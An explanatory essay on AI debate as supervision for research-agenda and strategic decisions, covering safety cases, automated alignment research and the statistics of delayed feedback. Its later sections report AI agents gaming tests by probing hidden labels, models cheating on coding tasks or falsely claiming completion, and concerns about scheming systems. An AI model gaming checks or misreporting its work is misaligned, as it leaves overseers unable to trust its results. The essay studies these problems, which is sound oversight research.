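# AI debate as supervision for research-direction and strategic decisions

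## AI debate and decisions about what to research

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, usually a person who knows less about the subject than they do, picks the winner. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI. A developer can use the judge's verdict to train the debaters, or a decision-maker can read the debate as advice.

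Most experiments on debate use questions with a known right answer, which choices about research rarely have. A laboratory may wait years to learn whether the project it chose was any good, and it normally never finds out what the rejected project would have produced. AI developers nevertheless plan to give AI systems a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Somebody will have to supervise the choice of what those systems work on. Whether debate could help is an open question that hardly anyone has tested directly.

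### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour by reward: a person or a program scores the system's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This depends on accurate scoring, which Irving and colleagues describe as getting harder in stages. For a simple task, such as picking up a block, a person can show a robot what to do. A person can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but can still see whether the robot managed one. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system could point them out, but the person may be unable to tell real flaws from invented ones, so each criticism needs to be criticised in turn. A debate continues this process until it reaches something the person can judge.

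Scalable oversight refers to methods that weaker supervisors use to evaluate the work of more capable AI systems. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, where a reader who doesn't understand the science can't say how to improve the report or even whether it is correct. A stronger supervisor would solve the problem, but none exists for the most capable system. If another AI system grades the work, someone still has to verify that its grades are reliable.

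A slightly wrong score can do more damage than one might expect, because training optimizes for whatever scores well. Geoffrey Irving, who later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, used the board game Go to make this point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained for long enough against a fixed, weak opponent becomes a bad player. It learns the tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A judge who can't follow the work is much like the weak opponent.

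### How a debate runs

Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of Christiano's work on splitting complex questions into easier ones. The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater profits from going easy on the other.

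The worked example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. Feeling certain is no reason for the judge to stop the debate, because a judge who stopped after the opening answers would have forgotten the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would never have heard of the expedited service.

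The debaters leave much unsaid in this exchange, such as what Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers are like. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single path through that tree, with each debater choosing the branch that best supports its side. This keeps debates short, but also makes them stricter than ordinary conversation. If Alice had changed her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because by then Bali had beaten Alaska.

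Irving and colleagues based their proposal for AI debate on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a lying debater keeps losing to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training by self-play, in which a system debates copies of itself, should push it towards honesty. They treat the claim as an empirical matter to check in each setting, and the mathematical guarantees that theorists have proved for debate assume idealised judges and debaters. Irving and colleagues also worried that people may keep the beliefs they held before the debate, and that many judgements require adding up several lines of evidence, while a debate pursues one. The second worry matters a lot for research strategy, where the case for a project often consists of many individually weak considerations.

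Retellings of the original game often omit two of its rules. Debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so nobody has to lie, though experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer to see whether the judge catches it. A debater may also argue that the question has no confident answer, and the judge should reward this if the debater can defend it. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. This rule is useful for questions about research, where the honest answer will sometimes be "nobody can tell yet."

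To find out whether a second debater helps, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has only one. They usually use consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023, and in their experiments the consultant had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who must decide whether to accept one model's answer is already the judge in a consultancy. Judges in several experiments did better with debate than with consultancy, though the advantage depends on the task and, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests, on the judge.

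### A training reward or a piece of advice

When the verdict serves as a training reward, the developer runs many debates and rewards the winners, hoping to produce a system that habitually gives honest answers. After training, the system can answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate this way and examines whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after hearing a critic.

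Using debate as advice requires no model training. A person facing a decision reads the arguments and then decides. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the ideal as one in which the person comes to understand why the answer is correct and uses the model as a tool without deferring to it.

Evidence that debate works for giving advice is only partial evidence that it works for training models, and vice versa. Michael said in October 2024 that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, but that the real goal, training models to be robustly truthful, was still quite far off. A better-informed judge is most of what the advice use needs, but only a starting point for the training use.

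The uses also differ in how much error they can tolerate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research system is safe to use inside an AI company. The argument allows the system to be wrong in a small share of cases because it assumes that a few mistakes do little harm and that training continues during use. A research director who commits a team for a year makes a single decision, so a low average error rate is little help if that decision is wrong. Unlike a reward signal, though, the director can ask a colleague, split the money or wait a month.

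One system can combine the two uses. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a copy of the trained system that cannot run code and only helps developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. Past verdicts have therefore trained the adviser. But the sample tasks are modest, such as finding a good rule for storing context in a piece of agent software, and Buhl and colleagues expect such tasks to take 5 to 15 days of human work. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements. Deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year is a much bigger task, and it is hard to see how to keep values out of it.

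### Research taste and tasks without an answer key

A research-direction decision determines which questions, projects or agendas get people, money or computing power. One example is deciding which of two teams gets the next block of computing time. A strategic decision commits an organisation to a broader course, such as delaying a new model until a safety project has finished. Both draw on research taste, the ability to judge, before the results are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

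A reader with research taste can tell which of two proposals is more worth a year of work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI models for this skill using pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They point out that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources. They had no answer key, so they scored the models against the preferences of experienced researchers, who often disagree. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that this kind of judgement, along with the skill of turning vague worries into precise questions, is now the main bottleneck in alignment research, since AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution.

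In November 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike published an essay on "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) built on the distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree, as they do about what a paper's results imply.

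A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the criteria are hard to write down. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among them. If judges made only random errors, a laboratory could ask more judges and average their answers. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, and a system that learns from their approval will learn the bias too, so their approval doesn't show that the system is correct.

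Scientists have often shared the same errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the error because they could test the idea by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on experiments in the same way, because the experiment that exposes an overconfident safety judgement might be the release of a dangerous system.

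Real projects mix these kinds of task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a quantitative social science study. Computing one statistic is a crisp task, but the agent also has to make many choices that have several plausible options, and to meet unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising.

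Debate is appealing here because it might reduce a large, fuzzy question to one small point that determines the answer, so that the judge only has to rule on that point. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of the small points will also be fuzzy, and that current forms of debate have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that share assumptions and so may fail together. They still think the method is worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of research decisions.

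### Two agendas and one year of funding

Suppose a laboratory can fund one of two alignment agendas for a year. Agenda A aims to stop AI models from cheating on programming tests. Its team can count the cheating before and after each change, so it gets measurable results within weeks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this sort of work "number-go-up", meaning that it is judged mainly by whether a clear metric improved. Agenda B is a theory of when training methods that work on today's models will keep working on much stronger ones. Its value, if it has any, would show only after years. Two AI debaters, one for each agenda, argue the choice before a research director who knows the field but has worked on neither agenda.

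The director can check some of what the debaters say. The debater for B might object that models can recognise A's tests, so a lower count of cheating may only show that the models have learned to avoid cheating when they detect a test. The debater for A might answer that the team has already hidden unmarked tests among ordinary work, which the director can ask to see. That line of argument ends much as the vacation debate did, with a fact that a non-expert can look up, and the director learns something useful whichever agenda wins.

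Other lines of argument don't end in a claim that is easy to check. The debater for A might say that B's theory covers only toy models and will never reach real ones. The debater for B might reply that theories of toy models have carried over before. The director then has to estimate how likely that is in this case, which is roughly the fuzzy question the debate was supposed to break down. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never revealed. Similarly, the laboratory won't find out for years whether agenda B works, and it may never find out if it funds A.

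Choosing what to research depends partly on value judgments, such as how much a modest improvement this year is worth compared with a chance of a large one later. Two directors could agree on every forecast and still choose differently. Michael doubts that training for truthfulness extends to value-laden questions like this, because nobody knows how to supply the oversight signal for them.

When the debate serves as advice, it only has to help the director more than an hour with a single consultant or an hour alone with the two proposals would. If the laboratory also uses the verdict as a reward, it makes the winner's way of arguing more common in later debates. It gives that reward on the day of the decision, long before anyone could know whether the director chose well.

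## Plans to automate alignment research and the part debate plays in them

A human director chose between the two agendas in the example. AI developers are working towards systems that would make such choices themselves. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Published plans for automating alignment research differ in how long people keep control of its direction, and in who or what checks the choice of direction after that.

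### Is checking research easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, set out the basic plan in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Researchers would build a system good enough to help them find better alignment methods, then use those methods on the next system, rather than try to solve alignment once and for all. People would still have to judge the system's research. Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, published that December, that they could, because evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research. OpenAI's plan of the same year called evaluation "substantially easier", especially with AI assistance. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* replied that this might be true, but that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate. Under OpenAI's plan, human reviewers judge the research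 with AI systems helping them find flaws, and debate is one way to organise that help.

The principle has exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Leike said what matters is whether the principle holds for the tasks people care about, and claimed that it does for academic research.

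The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, arguing that a system that optimises for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also optimises for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimises for the measure. He also argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals, only an exponentially smaller set are actually good, because being good is a further, demanding condition. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a promising document picked at random has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

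Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that the same argument applies to human authors. The argument would imply that almost all persuasive alignment work by people is bad, which Christiano thought was "kind of true and kind of not true." Its conclusion also doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill, which surely affects whether delegation works. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can see how they arrived at them, and so can trust the process as well as the result. An AI system might reach its proposal by one process and present a different, more human-looking one.

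Wentworth also gave a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The usual reply is that a client doesn't need such a procedure and can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. A flaw that is hard to find is also often easy to confirm once someone points it out. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Debate relies on this, because the judge only has to decide whether the flaw the opponent names is real, not establish that the proposal has no flaws.

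That reply is weaker for research agendas. A debater can name a flaw in an agenda, but usually can't prove the flaw is serious with something as concrete as a break-in. Christiano placed alignment between mathematics, where recognising a good answer is much easier than finding one, and fields that depend on complicated judgements. Some strands of alignment work are easier to evaluate than others. Wentworth thought evaluation was easy only in fields with robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment didn't have them yet.

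In the exchange, Leike thought the strong reading of the slogan, that reviewers can reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, was unlikely to be true. Leike was fairly optimistic about a weaker reading, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Leike also thought it mattered much more to avoid accepting bad proposals than to avoid rejecting good ones, since a developer can use more computing power to generate more proposals. This makes sense for finished pieces of research, but a funder who must spend this year's budget can't keep rejecting agendas until a safe one turns up.

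The dispute is still open. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question, since delegation is viable in general if checking is easy. But checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet.

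In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment plan. It committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year deadline for solving the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed the commitment but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023) that AI systems would take over research one type of task at a time, while people did the rest. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of tasks, to get up to a thousand times as much research. If choosing research directions is among the last tasks left to people, each hour of their judgement will steer far more research than it does today, and mistakes will do more harm.

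### A safety case built on debate

Debate plays its largest part in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the argument for using a debate-trained research system inside an AI company. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, also published the sketch as a long post. The plan has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Roughly, the most that one decision can cost, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, should be small next to the total value at stake.
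2. The developer trains the system through debate. In the version that UK AISI had in mind, one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the system didn't hold back in training, for example by never trying a good counterargument that it didn't want people to know about. Nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this.
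4. The developer keeps running debates and retraining the system while it is in use.

A model that imitates human judgement decides the debates. The developer uses two copies of the trained system. One copy works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Further debates test the paper, and the developer uses it only if it passes all of them. The other copy only gives advice, for instance on research priorities.

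Debate therefore bears on research direction by testing whether the research copy has proposed the right next step for the question at hand, and by testing the advice-only copy's answers. Developers still decide which questions to send to the data centre. UK AISI works through the safety argument for the research copy but notes that the advice-only copy needs a separate one, which would have to cover misleading advice, manipulation of staff, and staff relying on the advice so heavily that their own performance declines.

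Small questions of priority fit within these limits. If the adviser recommends the wrong one of two experiments to run first this week, the laboratory loses a few days, and later training can correct the habit. Choosing an agenda for a year fits badly, because a single mistake does serious damage. Retraining helps little, since the new training signal comes from more debates before the same kind of judge, and no research outcome arrives in time to show that the judge was wrong. UK AISI also restricts the system to questions on which it expects people to have less systematic bias. Choosing an agenda probably fails that test, and it involves value judgements, which are also excluded.

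A laboratory could also drift into an agenda through many small choices that each look low-stakes. The plan resets the data centre after every run so that errors can't build up across runs. But the developers remember advice from earlier runs, so errors could still build up through their decisions.

UK AISI doesn't claim the argument is strong with current techniques. It expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts, since reasoning failures and cognitive biases will remain even where moral and emotional bias matters less. As one remedy, it suggests letting debaters block claims they expect people to be systematically wrong about. This might block much of a debate about research strategy.

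### Checking the research or checking the researcher

Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge research only by examining it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book, or can look into who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. Researchers often have good evidence that their human colleagues are honestly trying to do good work. They have less such evidence about AI systems, so they need to check the output more carefully. Wentworth's reply to Christiano made much the same point.

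Debate mostly evaluates outputs. Carlsmith doubts that debate would let a large team of ordinary online workers assess a new piece of string theory, even if they split the job into small parts. At first, however, his plan only requires judging research as good as that of top human experts, which should be much easier for experts than judging vastly superhuman research.

Experiments also help judges evaluate much alignment research, as they do in biology or physics. Carlsmith calls other work conceptual, meaning that people can think and argue about the question but no later result shows who was right. He includes overall strategies in this category and expects conceptual work to guide the choice between empirical projects. People have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, judging by how long disagreements last in philosophy and politics. Alignment researchers also disagree about which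 existing alignment research is good, so even the standard "as good as a top human expert" leaves open which expert to ask. Debate may well improve the thinking and arguing, but it can't provide a result that settles the question.

Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical alignment research first and use the extra labour to test oversight methods, including debate, before relying on AI systems for conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major conceptual advances from AI to get through the first stage. During that stage, people could keep setting the overall strategy, with AI systems as advisers.

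Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Stastny, deals with the point at which people stop doing so. Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks, and make the strategic decisions. These include when to make AI more capable and how much effort to put into safety instead. Greenblatt and Stastny want several things to be true before anyone hands over this much:

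- The systems aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't covertly working against the people who rely on them.
- They faithfully pursue people's interests even on huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check.
- They can handle messy conceptual work, anticipate safety problems, and make good strategic decisions under great uncertainty and with poor feedback.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for judgement on a par with top human experts in safety research, though they admit that nobody really knows what level is enough. Because current experts disagree strongly about what to do, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that the AI systems might combine several ways of reasoning. They also expect more evidence and labour to clear up many of the disagreements. They tentatively guess that a well-prepared group of AI systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with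 about a month's lead, but they still consider a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

People could hand over some tasks to AI systems before others. If the systems could be trusted with everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems were good enough, although Greenblatt and Stastny think human work would eventually become too slow. They want people to keep control of long-run decisions about values in any case.

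In Carlsmith's terms, this is mostly process-focused evaluation. Developers test the systems before the handover and have to show that good behaviour on the tests will carry over to decisions they can't check. After the handover, no human judge rules on each strategic choice. Debate could help before the handover, for instance by testing whether a system's strategic arguments withstand an opponent's rebuttals, but a system that argues well about strategy may still choose badly.

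### How research could mislead without sabotage

Much of the worry about automated alignment research concerns AI systems that deliberately sabotage it. Bowkis and colleagues assume that no system does this and argue that the research could still lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Their team includes Irving, who helped invent debate, and Buhl and Pfau from the debate safety case, so this isn't criticism from people who dislike the method. The argument runs roughly as follows:

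1. An automated research programme has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming. To justify release, the estimate must show low risk and also be well calibrated.
2. Producing this estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers can't safely observe what a dangerous system would do with real power, so they use proxies such as honesty tests and must judge how much the proxies reveal. They also have to combine findings that may share the same mistaken assumption.
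3. AI systems that learn from human approval pick up people's systematic errors on these tasks.
4. Errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model under test what the test is for. Copies of one system tend to be wrong together, they produce more work than people can review properly, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.
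5. Later experiments may not expose the errors in time, because a misaligned system could already be in use.

If all five premises hold, the developer can be confidently wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. The fourth premise seems the least certain. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29 percent of samples. Those rates are serious, but testers caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their claim that the remaining errors will be worse than those in human research is a forecast, though the point about training for approval gives a good reason to expect it.

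Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research as hard to supervise. Steering requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Early in automation, people set the targets and high-level directions. Later, AI systems propose new directions and new ways to measure progress, while people allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

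Steering errors are unusually hard to find by checking papers, because every paper in a research programme can be correct even if nobody has studied the most important question. Debaters arguing over any one of those papers would have no flaw to point to. They would have to debate the whole programme, including the research that nobody did, and the judge would have to work out what that research might have found.

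### Automated researchers on measurable problems

Anthropic has tested how far automated researchers can get when a problem comes with a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem that resembles the supervision of superhuman AI. The task was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

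(trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a model's performance on a test. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

The nine agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas the agents hadn't used to develop it. The second-best method made coding performance worse. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup and found no statistically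 significant improvement.

The agents also found ways to cheat. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but they hadn't predicted any of the methods the agents used.

People chose the problem and the score, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. In early development runs, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Extra rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced the clustering somewhat. Wen and colleagues only remark on these preliminary runs and give no separate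 figures for debate, but theirs is a rare case of researchers using debate to help choose research ideas. Letting the agents run small experiments and change course worked better.

In the second, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each test of a training method took about half an hour on a single processor and gave the agents a combined score from three to five benchmarks. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

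For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks.

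They also tested directly whether the agents needed human direction. In thirty runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another thirty they chose their own. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, which seems to conflict with the April result. But the April directions were vague, while the August agents started with a specific idea or none, and all had read the same literature survey. In both experiments, people set the goal and the agents chose how to pursue it, so the agents didn't have to decide whether the week was better spent on sycophancy or deception.

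A later trial came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when a test takes half an hour and returns a number. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing the evaluations that agents optimise against. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Someone has to decide which of those failures to measure next, and there is no score for that decision. In the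 example of the two agendas, a team of these agents could start work on A immediately. Before they could work on B in the same way, somebody would have to find a measure of progress and persuade the director that it was a good one.

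## Late, sparse and one-sided feedback on research decisions

In Anthropic's August experiment, agents learned within about half an hour whether a training method had worked. The director choosing between agendas A and B gets far worse feedback. It arrives late, because the value of B would take years to show. It is sparse, because a laboratory makes few choices of this size and no two are alike. It is one-sided, because the laboratory sees only how the agenda it funded turned out.

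### How many decisions reveal a good supervisor

Delay alone can make feedback nearly useless for training. If a laboratory retrained its debaters every week and a research agenda took three years to show whether it worked, the laboratory would retrain them about 156 times before learning how the first decision turned out, and the feedback would apply to a version of the debaters it had replaced years earlier.

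Having few decisions makes skill hard to detect. Suppose a supervisor picks the better of two agendas 60 percent of the time, and someone wants to tell this supervisor from a coin flip. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of noticing real skill. It then needs roughly this many decisions:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

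Here p is how often the supervisor picks the better agenda, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two standards. For p = 0.6, the answer is about 194 decisions. For p = 0.55, it is about 780, because halving the supervisor's edge over chance roughly quadruples the number. A laboratory that made ten such decisions a year would need about 19 years to recognise a supervisor with p = 0.6 and about 78 years to recognise one with p = 0.55.

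Finding out whether debate helps takes even longer. If directors chose correctly 55 percent of the time alone and 60 percent after a debate, a comparison by the same standards would need about 1,530 decisions of each kind. The formula also treats decisions as independent, but a director who funds five projects because of one belief about how future models will work has made closer to one decision than five.

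Skill is easier to measure in forecasting than in choosing research agendas. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did this in nine months because enough of its questions resolved in that time, whereas it may take years to learn whether an agenda was a good choice.

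### The project that nobody funded

All these counts assume that somebody eventually sees how both agendas would have turned out, but normally nobody does. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the same difficulty in bail decisions. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore selected by the judge's own decisions and are not a random sample.

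D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a graduate student consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had granted. But if the officer had refused a loan that the system would have granted, there was no repayment record to check.

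Suppose a director funds 30 of 100 proposals, and 12 of them succeed. A debate would also have picked 30, including 15 that the director funded, of which 6 succeeded. The debate's other 15 picks weren't funded, so they might all have failed or all have succeeded. Its success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent, compared with the director's 40 percent, and the records aren't enough to determine which chose better. They are even less helpful when the director has two agendas to choose from and can fund only one. If the debate picks the same agenda as the director, it doesn't change the decision, and if it picks the other one, nobody sees how that agenda would have turned out.

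Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Roughly, an evaluator takes the people a lenient judge released, uses the algorithm to reject some of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the failure rates. This works when many judges handle large numbers of similar cases, but a laboratory may have one director and a dozen proposals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from cases that experts consistently decide the same way, when there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. But experts in alignment research often disagree, and they may share a mistake when they agree.

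Researchers can learn more from a randomised trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues show, as D'Amour explains, that if researchers randomise which decisions people make with AI help, they can measure the difference in accuracy between assisted and unassisted people even though some outcomes stay hidden. One condition is that the decision on one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which is mostly true of loans. But research projects compete for the same engineers and build on each other's findings, so funding one project can change what another would have achieved.

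### When experience improves judgement

A director with twenty years in the field might seem able to manage without statistics. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust that sort of experience. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were impressively good, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

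- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues. A building about to collapse in a fire probably gives early signs. The future price of a stock probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on any public sign.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Choosing a research direction may partly meet the first condition. An experienced reader will spot some faults in proposals, such as a test that couldn't fail. Nobody knows how well such cues predict an agenda's value ten years later. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as close to hopeless, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The cues available when choosing an agenda are probably more reliable than those in political forecasting but less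 reliable than those in firefighting.

Choosing a research agenda mostly fails the second condition, because a researcher may run hundreds of small experiments and quickly see the results but will live through only a few agendas. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that financial analysts and psychotherapists get on their long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They also point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, and have trouble telling which are which. Someone with an excellent record of designing experiments could therefore feel just as sure about agendas without being as skilled at choosing them.

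People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he predicted. Similarly, a director who gives the best engineers to a favoured agenda learns very little from its success about whether it was the better agenda.

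These conditions apply to intuition, and they matter here even though a judge in a debate is supposed to reason. The debate over A and B came down to how likely a theory of toy models was to carry over to real ones. The director has no way to calculate that and must rely on an impression. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce strong conviction. A good opponent might help by challenging an account that seems too consistent. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar exercise, the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone writes down why.

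### Learning from the verdict alone

With only ten decisions a year, a developer who waited for real outcomes before rewarding debaters would have almost nothing to train on, so in practice the judge's opinion has to serve as the reward. If the judge is too easily impressed by, say, analogies with the history of physics, debaters who use them will win more often and training will make such analogies more common. A judge of programming debates with the same weakness could run the code and notice the problem, but for research decisions the correction comes years later or not at all.

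When debate serves only as advice, nothing reinforces the debaters' bad habits, but the judge doesn't improve either, because a person who never learns which side was right can't learn which kinds of argument tend to mislead or how much weight to give debates. Practising on questions with known answers would help if the skill carries over to research strategy, but testing whether it does would again require knowing how research decisions turned out.

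### Early signals that stand in for outcomes

Laboratories can't wait, so they use proxy signals, each of which has its own way of going wrong.

| Proxy signal | Usual delay | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gains | Minutes to weeks | The score rises, but the ability or safety it stands for does not |
| Reviewers' scores | Weeks to months | Reviewers share a mistaken view of what matters |
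| Adoption by other researchers | Months to years | Convenient work spreads faster than important work |
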